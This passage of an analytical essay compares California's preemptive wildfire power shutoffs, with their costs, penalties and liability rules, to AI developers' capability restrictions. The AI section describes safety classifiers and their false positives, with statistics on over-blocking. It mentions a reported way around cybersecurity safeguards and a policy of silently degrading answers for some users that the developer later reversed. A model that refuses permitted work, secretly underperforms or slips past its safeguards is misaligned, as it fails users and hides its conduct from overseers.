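PG&E now considers transmission lines whenever it plans a power cut. It estimates each tower's chance of failing at a given wind speed, accounting for corrosion and wear. This fixes the most obvious gap in the 2018 plan. But the estimate depends partly on inspection records, and in 2018 those records would not have shown the worn hook, so a utility that neglects inspections will also make worse decisions about when to cut power.

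### Edison's transmission lines and the Eaton Fire

The line that started the Eaton Fire in January 2025 was already out of service, so Edison could not have prevented the fire by adding it to a planned power cut.

The County of Los Angeles Fire Department (2026) traced the fire to arcing on the idle tower after an 18-month investigation, with help from the state fire agency and outside specialists in electricity and metals. Lieff Cabraser's *Official CAL FIRE Report Blames Edison for Eaton Fire* (2026), a summary by a law firm that represents fire victims, adds that hot metal particles fell from the tower into dry brush at about 6:11 p.m. The evidence included laboratory tests and video of the arcing.

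How the current got into the idle line is less certain. Edison had left other transmission lines in the area energized, and it told the CPUC that it had detected a fault on one of its lines around when the fire started. This fits the victims' lawyers' theory of a surge on a nearby live line. Edison has said that its equipment was likely associated with the ignition (Taxin and Weber, 2026, *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19*), but its chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, says that exactly how the fire started may never be known (Stone, 2026, *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked*).

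If the lawyers are right, switching off the live lines would probably have prevented the fire. But this would have been a much bigger step than turning off local lines, since transmission lines can supply whole cities. Removing the idle line years earlier would have prevented the fire at that tower without anyone losing power. Edison's executives have said they kept the line because they thought it might be useful later, Pasadena Now reported.

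In both fires, the danger came from equipment that the utility had not treated as a likely source. A precautionary cut can only protect against failures that someone has thought to look for. This limitation could be more serious for AI, where developers are still discovering what their models can do.

### The report after each event

A utility must report to the CPUC after every cut, and also if it prepares for one and then decides against it. This is why PG&E had to explain its decision in November 2018. The current requirements are in the CPUC's *Template for Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event and Lessons Learned Report* (2026). Among other things, the utility must provide:

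- the thresholds, forecasts and actual weather readings for each circuit;
- its comparison of the fire risk with the harm from the outage, and the alternatives it considered;
- any damage that crews found before restoring power;
- the number of people who did not receive each required notice, and the reasons;
- all complaints and claims;
- an assessment of whether its thresholds were adequate.

A senior executive, vice president or higher, must sign a utility's report on a power cut under penalty of perjury. PG&E filed its report on the May 2026 cut 15 days after the power came back. It listed 21 complaints, five of them about notices. The CPUC publishes these reports, and anyone can comment on them. Utilities also file a report by March 1 covering the whole previous year.

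The CPUC's safety staff then check whether the utility followed the rules. For example, the CPUC's *2020 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post Event Report Review* examined PG&E's reports on its seven shutoff events that year. The staff relied on those reports and on public comments, so they depended heavily on what PG&E told them.

The CPUC deliberately calls this a "compliance review". Staff check whether customers received their notices on time and whether the report is complete, which are both fairly easy to determine. They do not decide whether the utility should have cut the power, so a utility could pass the review after an unnecessary cut or fail it after a cut that prevented a disaster.

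## What preemptive power cuts cost and who pays

California's utilities rarely cut power preemptively before 2019. In the fall of that year they did so on a scale the CPUC's rules had not addressed, and the state has argued about the costs ever since.

### The power cuts of October 2019

PG&E began switching off lines just after midnight on October 9, 2019, ahead of dry winds that reached 69 mph in Sonoma County. By the next morning it had cut power in parts of 35 counties. Technosylva's *2019 PSPS Event Wildfire Risk Analysis Report* (2021) shows that PG&E took almost 90 hours to restore power to everyone in the first group of counties. Two more cuts followed that month. The larger, from October 26 to 29, affected almost a million customers, or about 2.7 million people.

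The CPUC's *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (DeAngelis, 2021) lists 13 cuts by the three utilities in October and November 2019. The utilities switched off 2.15 million customer accounts, each usually a household or a business, counting an account again each time it lost power. PG&E was responsible for 90% of the total. Some of its customers lost power repeatedly, such as Anthony Gantner of St. Helena, who went without it for eight or nine days, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E ducks negligence suit over wildfire prevention shutoffs*.

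The CPUC had foreseen much of what went wrong. When it rejected SDG&E's shutoff plan in 2009, it listed 15 kinds of harm that a long outage could do, which the CPUC's *Decision Adopting Phase 3 Revised and Additional Guidelines and Rules* (2021) repeats. For example, phone networks could start to fail after 4 to 12 hours as their backup batteries ran down, and pumping stations that supplied both households and firefighters had no backup power. Ten years later:

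- PG&E gave no advance notice to about 50,000 customers. About 1,100 of them were in its program for people with medical needs.
- PG&E's website was down or not working for most of the time, according to the law firm Stoel Rives' *Regulatory Update*, and its outage maps were inaccurate.
- Communication networks failed, and PG&E had not properly coordinated backup power for them.
- Some communities lost critical water facilities.
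- Edison published illegible maps and did not provide information in languages other than English, according to the CPUC (2021).

Outages are most dangerous for people who need electricity for breathing machines or refrigerated medicine. Nearly 77,000 of the 2.15 million account shutoffs, or 3.6%, involved a customer with medical needs. The CPUC's 2009 list also mentioned poor households, which are less able to replace spoiled food, rent a generator or pay for a hotel. Edison customers who did not read English might also have received no warning they could understand.

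### Estimates of the economic loss

Nobody kept an official total of what the outages cost. Bisnow's *Why NorCal's Shut-Off, Fire Cost Are So Hard To Quantify* reported that officials were not sure which agency was supposed to keep one. The available figures therefore come from models and vary widely.

Stanford scholar Michael Wara made an early estimate of the cost of the October 9 cut, using a calculator developed by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a software company. According to News Sniffer's *California power outages could cost region more than $2bn, some experts say*, his estimate was $65 million for households alone and $2.5 billion with small businesses included, which puts nearly all of the loss on small businesses. He left out large businesses because PG&E was mostly cutting power to suburban, rural and steep areas.

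The Manhattan Institute (2020), a free-market think tank, estimated that the same cut cost customers between $847 million and $1.69 billion, or roughly $1,150 to $2,300 per account. It based this on the "value of lost load", the amount customers would pay to avoid losing a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Dividing California's economic output by its electricity use gives a crude estimate of $11.75 per kilowatt-hour. A 2013 study for Maryland's regulator instead added up losses such as spoiled food and missed wages, and found that a four-day outage would cost a household without a generator $726 to $1,104. The think tank used $10 to $20 per kilowatt-hour, or about $160 to $320 a day for a typical home.

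These methods are reasonable for estimating losses such as spoiled food and missed restaurant sales, but they work badly for the people at greatest risk. If every kilowatt-hour has the same value, a poor household that uses little electricity counts for less than a rich one that uses a lot, and a breathing machine counts for almost nothing because it draws so little power. Analysts would have to add a separate figure for deaths and illness, as PG&E now tries to do when it compares a fire with an outage.

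Manhattan Institute's *Playing with Fire* also estimates the benefits of power cuts. It puts the average cost of a large fire started by electrical equipment at $530 million, counting deaths, destroyed buildings, burned land and firefighting. It estimates the chance of such a fire over three days, in an area with 1,000 miles of line, at 0.24% on average and 2.4% when both the weather and the equipment are bad. Switching off those lines when both are bad would therefore prevent an expected loss of about $12.5 million. The study concludes that cuts cost more than they save unless they affect few customers.

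This conclusion depends heavily on how much more likely fires become in dangerous weather. The study multiplies the average risk by ten, a number based on judgment, without data on the condition of PG&E's equipment. Fires also come in clusters. By the study's count, electrical equipment started 14 destructive fires in PG&E's territory in October 2017 alone. At $530 million per fire, the October 9 cut would have been worth its cost if it prevented two or three fires, which is implausible in an ordinary windy week but quite possible in a storm like the one in 2017.

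### Damage found on lines that were off

Utilities usually defend a cut by pointing to the damage their crews find before restoring power. After the October 9 cut, PG&E's crews found 193 cases of damage, such as a branch lying across two wires. PG&E's staff judged that 116 of these would probably have caused an electric arc if the power had been on.

The CPUC hired Technosylva, the company whose fire simulations PG&E also uses, to estimate what might have happened. Technosylva simulated 24 hours of fire spread from each of 114 of the 116 places. The other two had nothing nearby to burn. Together the simulated fires reached more than 18,800 buildings and 36,000 people and burned about 275,000 acres.

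The cut may have prevented fewer than 114 fires, because the simulations assume that every arc starts a fire. They also assume that no firefighters respond, and in some cases Technosylva moved the start of the fire to the hours with the worst weather. The totals add the fires together, so a building in the path of two fires counts twice. PG&E, which had an interest in justifying the cut, decided which damage would have caused an arc, and the CPUC published the results without validating them.

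The average simulated fire burned 2,412 acres, but real fires are usually much smaller. The three utilities reported 2,583 fires from 2014 to 2018, and only 10 burned more than 1,000 acres, according to the Manhattan Institute. Most of those fires presumably started in calmer weather, though, so the true figure for October 9 is probably in between.

The damage count can also miss fires that a cut prevented. For example, wires that swing into each other may show no damage if the power is off. During the cut, 99 other wildfires were active in California, so firefighters might have struggled to respond to many more.

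If all 18,800 buildings in Technosylva's result had burned down, replacing them would have cost about $11.8 billion at the Manhattan Institute's price of $628,000 each. The power cut would have been worth its estimated cost to customers if it prevented only 7% to 14% of that loss, but nobody knows whether it prevented that much.

The simulations are more useful for showing where a cut is worthwhile. Of the 114 simulated fires, the worst 20 accounted for 67% of the people affected, and 25 reached fewer than ten people each. PG&E might have kept the power on in some of the areas where those 25 fires occurred, at little risk to anyone's home.

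### Fewer and smaller cuts since 2019

PG&E's power cuts became much smaller after 2019. One sign is that its lost revenue from electricity sales during the cuts fell from $13.8 million in 2019 to $4.9 million in 2020. Edison's lost revenue fell only slightly, from $563,000 to $500,000, and SDG&E's rose from $226,000 to $360,000.

PG&E reports that its preemptive power cuts affected 1.9 million fewer customers in 2024 than in 2019, a drop almost as large as its total for October and November 2019. Its cut in May 2026 was also small, but the warnings of October 2026 suggest that one windy season could reverse much of this progress.

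### Who pays for an outage

Customers bear most of the cost. A restaurant owner whose food spoils during a power cut normally gets no compensation from the utility. Local governments and charities also pay, because they have to look after people who cannot stay in a home without power.

When a power cut reduces a utility's sales and it collects less than the CPUC has authorized, the usual rules let it raise rates in the next period to make up the difference. It can recover the costs of planning the cut and inspecting the lines afterward in the same way. *Fire on the Mountain*, a City Journal opinion piece by a co-author of the Manhattan Institute study, reports that PG&E expected its cuts to cost it $525 million from 2020 to 2022, not counting customers' losses. Customers can therefore bear the utility's costs through higher rates, in addition to their own losses, such as spoiled food.

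Lost sales would give PG&E little reason to avoid a cut, even if it could never recover them. They came to $13.8 million in all of 2019, less than 2% of the lowest Manhattan Institute estimate of the cost of the October 9 cut alone. These figures support the study's description of preemptive cuts as a form of "low-cost insurance" for the utility.

### The CPUC's response

Since 2012, CPUC rules had required the utilities to weigh the harm from an outage against the reduction in fire risk. The consumer group TURN asked PG&E and SDG&E for this analysis and concluded that neither company had done it. In June 2021, the CPUC found that all three utilities had largely failed to identify the dangers of the 2019 outages, let alone weigh them, and that this may have led to more cuts than necessary.

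Many of the groups involved wanted large fines. The CPUC was reluctant to impose them because the utilities had needed to respond to dangerous weather. Instead, it barred the companies from recovering revenue lost during future power cuts until they showed they had improved at weighing the harm to the public.

This penalty targets the right problem but is very small. The parties later disagreed about how to calculate it. Applied to 2019, the utilities' method would have cost PG&E $5.5 million and TURN's would have cost it $14.5 million. Even the larger figure is less than $8 for each PG&E account shutoff in October and November of that year. Two competing proposals before the CPUC (2023) both rejected the utilities' narrower method and made shareholders cover the shortfall.

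In a separate case, the CPUC penalized PG&E $106 million, mostly for failing to notify customers. It subtracted $86 million for bill credits that PG&E's shareholders had already funded at the governor's request. The remaining $20 million went to more bill credits and a portable battery program.

The $106 million was a more serious penalty, about $56 for each time an account was shut off in the three cuts it covered. It gave PG&E a good reason to fix its website and notices but no reason to make fewer cuts, because PG&E would have owed nothing for an unnecessary cut that it had announced perfectly.

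### Can customers sue?

Gantner sued PG&E in 2019 on behalf of everyone who had lost power, asking for $2.5 billion. He claimed the cuts had become necessary because PG&E had neglected its lines for decades. He did not argue that the cuts broke the CPUC's rules.

California law lets customers sue a utility for unlawful acts, but not if the lawsuit would interfere with the CPUC's work. The California Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Gantner's would. Liu (2023), in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, wrote the court's opinion and gave several reasons:

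- The CPUC wants utilities to base the decision on public safety. If they owed damages for outages, they might start considering their own legal risk as well.
- The CPUC already reviews cuts, and a jury would be carrying out a second review of the same events.
- Lawsuits could raise utilities' costs, or push them to spend more on maintenance than the CPUC had planned for when it set rates.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had asked for the ruling, then held in *Anthony Gantner v. PG&E Corporation* that state law barred Gantner's claim.

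The decision leaves a gap because the CPUC can order bill credits but cannot award damages, such as compensation for a shop owner's lost business. Liu acknowledged that some customers might get nothing and wrote that they should take this up with the legislature. The court left open whether customers could sue over a cut that violated the CPUC's rules. It also did not rule on PG&E's argument that its terms of service protect it whenever it believes a cut is necessary for safety.

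The court's first reason is weaker as economics than as law. Utilities already have to consider their liability for fires, so money still affects the decision when claims for outages are barred. The utility has a financial reason to cut power and hardly any to keep it on.

Gantner's theory also had some merit, because PG&E's customers were bearing the losses from its poor maintenance. But once a line is in bad condition and the wind is rising, a utility that owes damages for cutting the power has a reason to leave it on and risk a fire.

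### When is a cut worth its cost?

If the goal is to keep the total expected loss as low as possible, a utility should cut power when:

chance of a fire × loss from the fire > cost of the outage

The chance in question is that the line will start a serious fire if it stays on. The same rule could apply to other precautionary shutoffs, including restrictions on an AI model.

Suppose a line has a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a $10 billion fire during a windstorm, an expected loss of $5 million. Switching the line off would cost $8 million in total, so the power should stay on. But the utility bears only $0.4 million of the outage cost. If it is liable for the whole fire, it compares $5 million with $0.4 million and cuts the power.

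If the chance of a fire is instead 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 million and the power should go off. But if the law caps the utility's liability at $300 million, the utility's expected loss is only $0.3 million. That is less than the $0.4 million it would pay for the outage, so it leaves the power on.

| Chance of fire | Whose costs | Expected fire loss | Outage cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
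| 1 in 2,000 | Everyone's | $5 million | $8 million | Leave on |
| 1 in 2,000 | Fully liable utility's | $5 million | $0.4 million | Cut |
| 1 in 1,000 | Everyone's | $10 million | $8 million | Cut |
| 1 in 1,000 | Utility's, with a $300 million cap | $0.3 million | $0.4 million | Leave on |

With these costs, a utility should cut the power when the chance of a fire is above 1 in 1,250. The fully liable utility cuts it above 1 in 25,000, which is far too cautious. The utility with capped liability waits until the chance is above 1 in 750.

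The two errors cancel out if the utility bears the same share of both losses. In this example it pays 5% of the outage cost, so it would make the right choice if it also paid 5% of the fire damage, or $500 million. Lawmakers could not rely on a cap to achieve this, because a cap is a fixed amount and the right amount would differ for every fire. A utility that paid only 5% of the damage would also have much less reason to trim trees and replace old hooks.

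California's utilities seem more likely to cut power too readily than too reluctantly. If Edison expected to repay the Wildfire Fund the maximum of about $4 billion, it would cut power in this example at any risk above 1 in 10,000. If it saw only a 10% chance that the CPUC would make it repay that much, its threshold would be 1 in 1,000, which is close to the right one.

Utilities also do not always behave as this arithmetic predicts. PG&E faced uncapped strict liability in November 2018 and still left its lines on before the Camp Fire.

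### Charging utilities for outages

The most direct remedy is to make the utility pay for the outage. If the fully liable utility in the example had to pay the full $8 million, it would make the right choice in both cases. It would also have a stronger reason to repair its lines, since safer lines need fewer power cuts.

This remedy would be dangerous, however, if combined with a low liability cap. The utility with the $300 million cap would compare $8 million in outage costs with $0.3 million in expected fire liability, and would not cut power until the chance of a fire reached about 1 in 38. A state that charges for outages therefore also has to keep liability for fires high.

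The CPUC might also let the utility pass the charge on to its customers, who would then be funding their own compensation. Customers who expected full compensation would have less reason to buy a battery. Measuring each customer's loss would be slow and expensive, although a fixed payment per day would avoid most of the delay and expense.

The most serious objection to charging utilities for outages is that a manager worried about the bill might hesitate when a cut is needed. An unnecessary outage can kill people, but a missed cut can destroy a town. Setting the charge somewhat below the full cost of an outage would allow for this. Alternatively, the state could pay customers from a fund whose financing did not depend on how often a utility cut power. This would give customers some compensation without changing the utility's decision.

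### Having a regulator weigh both costs

A regulator could make the comparison itself, since it has no shareholders to protect. But the CPUC concluded in 2012 that only the utility knows its equipment well enough to decide in real time. A regulator might also be just as cautious as a fully liable utility. If officials kept the power on and a town burned, they would be easy to blame, whereas the harm from an unnecessary outage is spread over thousands of people.

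It would be more practical for the CPUC to set the method in advance and check afterward whether the utility followed it. The CPUC could set a value for avoiding an hour without power, higher for people who depend on medical equipment, and require every utility to include in its comparison the chance that a line will start a fire. PG&E's published comparison appears to leave that chance out. The CPUC could then penalize a utility for cutting power when its own figures did not justify it, unlike the 2019 penalties, which were for poor notices.

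Neither remedy solves the problem of estimating the risk. The right choice in the example depends on whether the chance of a fire is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 1,000, and probably no one can forecast that precisely for a single line. Making outages less harmful would help more. If batteries and better switches reduced the cost of the outage from $8 million to $4 million, cutting the power would be the right choice at either probability.

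## How AI developers restrict capabilities and what users lose

A capability shutoff is a precautionary restriction on a deployed AI model. It can be as narrow as blocking one class of requests while leaving the rest of the model available, or as broad as withdrawing the model. A utility, by contrast, can do little with a dangerous power line except switch it off.

Anthropic has used nearly every form of capability restriction. On June 9, 2026, it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is available to anyone and has strong safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to users Anthropic has approved. Anthropic kept this division in its November release, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

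### From blocked requests to full withdrawal

The narrowest form of restriction blocks one class of requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four classes: offensive cybersecurity, a large part of advanced biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model ("distillation"), and a few tasks in building frontier AI. A company that connects its software to Fable 5 gets no answer to these requests unless it has set up an alternative.

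In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable "fallback" model answers instead. Biology requests currently go to Claude Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The app notifies the user of the switch, and the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Anthropic argues that this is far better for users than a refusal. Utilities have no close equivalent, which would be a power line that could still run the lights during a windstorm but not the oven.

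A developer can also reserve a capability for users it has vetted. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service, based partly on their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

In a limited release, the public does not get the model at all. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to about 50 partners in April 2026 through a program called Project Glasswing. In June it announced an expansion to about 150 more organizations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The purpose was to let defenders fix software flaws before attackers had models that could find them. Anthropic said a general release would need safeguards that it had not yet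 built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built either.

Some customers can benefit from Mythos without controlling it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that runs the model on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask Mythos to do anything else, so they have much less opportunity to misuse it.

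The broadest restriction is withdrawing a model entirely. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a government order and restored them about three weeks later. Withdrawal denies every user all of the model's capabilities, but it is the only restriction that works when nobody knows which requests are dangerous. This could matter if a model has an ability nobody tested for, much as PG&E had not considered the line that started the Camp Fire.

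### How a safety classifier works

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as risky. It is closer to the fast-trip settings on PG&E's lines than to a preemptive power cut, because the main model stays on until something triggers the classifier. Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and stored memory, so a user can trigger one without typing anything unusual.

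Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company revised its biology classifier. Staff rewrote the "constitution", Anthropic's term for the set of rules that separates allowed from restricted content. They consulted experts, produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier on those examples, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests.

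A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, which is a false positive. Both mistakes are hard to avoid because the same question can come from people with opposite purposes. A request to find flaws in a program might come from the company that wrote it or from someone who wants to break in. Someone developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop.

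A classifier blocks requests past a chosen point on a scale from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Anthropic deliberately sets that point well inside the harmless part, leaving a safety margin before the first request that is actually risky. If the classifier misjudges a request slightly, what gets through will probably still be harmless. But the margin consists almost entirely of harmless requests, so widening it blocks more of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the cybersecurity margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier release.

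The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless requests a wide margin blocks for each harmful one. Suppose 10 out of 1 million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block about 10 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. This happens even though the classifier is quite accurate, because nearly all the requests it checks are harmless.

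The table compares it with a classifier that has a narrower margin.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90% | 99% |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 9 | 9.9 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |

Widening the margin stops 0.9 more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones. This is 10,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one, ten times the average. If each wrongly blocked request costs the user an average of 50 cents in time, the wider margin is worthwhile only if stopping one more harmful request prevents over $5,000 of expected harm. Blocking requests that could help someone build a biological weapon might easily meet this test, but blocking questions about a minor software bug probably would not.

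### What users lost at launch

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Independent evaluators recorded higher rates, probably because their tests contain more difficult science than ordinary conversations do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collected their results:

- Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an index, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks.
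- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%.
- Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

The Vals AI results also show how much a fallback can help. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the difference was only 0.22 points. So the average user lost very little, while someone working in biology could lose most of what was new about the model. Power cuts similarly do the most harm to the few customers who need electricity for medical equipment.

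Users still lose some performance when a fallback model takes over. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over. Some of this gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder.

Many complaints were about very simple prompts. Silicon Canals pointed out that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without switching to the weaker model. Mike Famulare, a disease-modeling scientist at the Gates Foundation, reported a fallback after typing only "hello!", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, publicly agreed that the safeguards were too sensitive.

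Anthropic had expected this. It blocked almost all biology at launch because it did not yet have a more precise classifier, and waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This defense seems fairly strong, because a biologist who got an answer from Opus 4.8 on June 9 was no worse off than on June 8, whereas a household in a power cut loses something it already had. The defense is weaker for people who paid for Fable 5 expecting help with biology, and it does not apply to restrictions a developer adds later.

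### A stricter classifier in July, then looser ones

Anthropic added such a restriction when Fable 5 returned on July 1. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases. The company said the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The newsletter AInauten mentioned a drop of about 10 points on one outside benchmark compared with June, but a single secondhand figure is weak evidence.

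The new classifier probably had little benefit. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. An attacker blocked by Fable 5 could therefore have used another model. But Anthropic was working with the government to get Fable 5 back into use, so it had a strong reason to accept more false positives.

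The company then loosened its safeguards twice. In August, a revised biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health and schoolwork. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, blocking had by then become a running joke, and some users had reported sessions that stopped mid-task.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a new policy that lets the public use the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop ways of exploiting them.

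Anthropic's August announcement gives the reduction in fallbacks but no figure for harmful requests missed, so it is hard to judge whether the looser safeguards are also less safe. If the wide-margin classifier in the example became 85% less likely to flag harmless requests, it would block 1,500 of them instead of 10,000. That would be a pure gain if it still caught 99% of harmful requests, but a trade-off if it caught fewer. Developers should publish figures for both harmless requests blocked and harmful requests missed, since either number alone can make a classifier look good.

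False positives remained after the September release. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of difficult computer tasks, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 60.9%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gap came from tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards had intervened. The test covers subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cybersecurity, according to the post. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than five points.

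Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. The classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they triggered more readily than Opus 5's.

Since at least September, Anthropic has also charged users for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer appears. The company says this discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that these classifiers have the lowest false positive rates. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. The policy may well deter attackers, but someone with a harmless biology question can pay for a refusal and then pay again for the answer from Opus.

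### Access for vetted users

The August revision did little for professional biologists. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unsuitable for biology research and drug development. These researchers have to apply for access to Mythos through a verification program, which had enrolled its first participants by September in partnership with the U.S. government.

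The program for cybersecurity is more developed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, which have included Mythos models since October 2026:

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized simulated attacks | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
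| Specialized | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

Applicants must verify their identity, and the higher levels require much more. A small testing firm that lacks a recognized credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference. The U.S. government helps review applications for Specialized access. Some activities, such as extortion and election interference, remain prohibited for everyone.

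Vetting takes into account who is asking, which is information a classifier usually lacks. A hospital's security team and a criminal might type the same request, and no adjustment to the safety margin can separate them. Anthropic says it already considers how trustworthy an account appears when it applies safeguards to its Opus models, but a formal application provides far better evidence.

The restrictions burden people who cannot easily prove what they do. An independent researcher can get only Defense access, a new firm may have to wait a year, and in September Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain organizations in the United States. Vetting also cannot rule out misuse by a dishonest employee or through a stolen account. Anthropic requires approved organizations to follow security rules and generally keeps records of their use, so it can at least investigate misuse afterward.

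### Restrictions that users could not see

Most of Fable 5's restrictions came with a notice, but at launch one did not. Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card that it would reduce the quality of the model's answers, without telling the user, when the model detected certain work on developing frontier AI, such as building infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

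AI researchers objected to the policy within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to a work tool in an underhanded way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, who has proposed alternatives to AI lawsuits, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI dangers to justify monopolistic behavior.

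By the next day Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the restriction visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Such requests now trigger an ordinary fallback with a notice.

Anthropic defended the original policy by saying it avoided helping the people most willing to break its rules. If those people do not know about a restriction, they have no reason to switch to another model. But harmless users who do not know about it also have no reason to rephrase the question, try a competitor or complain, and they may build on a deliberately weakened answer. Hiding a restriction also makes it almost impossible for outsiders to count false positives.

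The 0.03% figure also understates the harm because no AI researcher could tell whether their own request was among the roughly 300 per million affected, so all of them had reason to doubt the answers they got. PG&E's customers at least knew when their power was off, and the CPUC still penalized the company, mainly for failing to notify them.

Visible restrictions can be hard to track too. When Fable 5 switched models in Anthropic's coding tool, the tool recorded the change in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

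### Applying the power-cut rule to AI

For an AI model, the rule for power cuts needs one more term, because a restriction prevents only the harm that would not happen anyway. A developer should restrict a capability when:

chance of a disaster × loss from the disaster × share of that loss prevented > cost to users

Suppose that, over a year, answering one class of requests creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster, an expected loss of $10 million. Refusing these requests would cost harmless users $8 million. If no other model has the same ability, the developer should refuse the requests.

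If competitors offer the same ability and half of the attackers would switch to their models, refusing prevents only $5 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs. Refusing can become worthwhile again if the developer falls back to a weaker model that meets most harmless users' needs but is no use to an attacker, because users might then lose only $2 million.

| Restriction | Expected harm prevented | Cost to users | Best choice |
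|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, no rival model | $10 million | $8 million | Restrict |
| Refusal, rival models available | $5 million | $8 million | Do not restrict |
| Fallback, rival models available | $5 million | $2 million | Restrict |

Harmless users could also switch to rival models, as attackers do, which would reduce the cost to them. If switching were easy enough to bring that cost from $8 million to below $5 million, refusing would be worthwhile after all. The stricter classifier of July 2026 is a clearer case, because other models could do everything in the Amazon report, so blocking it in Fable 5 prevented very little harm. The behavior the classifier targeted therefore doesn't justify it, but Anthropic could still defend it as part of a safety margin against more dangerous requests.

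An AI developer that restricts its models can lose customers, unlike the utility in the power-cut example, which paid only 5% of the cost of an outage. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that directs users' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the safeguards. The article describes the September changes as part of an effort to keep customers.

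Competition therefore has some of the same effect on a developer that a charge for outages would have on a utility. It gives the developer a reason to reduce false positives, which PG&E largely lacked in 2019. It also creates the same danger, because a company that loses money by taking precautions but doesn't pay for disasters will take too few precautions.

Liability would also affect the developer's choice. Suppose it would lose $3 million in profit by refusing the requests and $0.5 million by using a fallback. With no liability, it would save money by doing neither, although it might still choose a restriction out of concern for its reputation or the public. If it could owe at most $1 billion, its expected damages would be $1 million, so it would use the fallback rather than do nothing, but it would not refuse the requests. If it could owe the full $10 billion, its expected damages would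 be $10 million, and it would choose either restriction over none.

Full liability could also make the developer too cautious. When rival models are available, refusing the requests removes the developer's $10 million in expected damages but prevents only $5 million of harm. The other $5 million of harm occurs through competitors' models, and the competitors become liable for it. The developer would refuse even when users lost more than the public gained, just as a fully liable utility cuts power too often.

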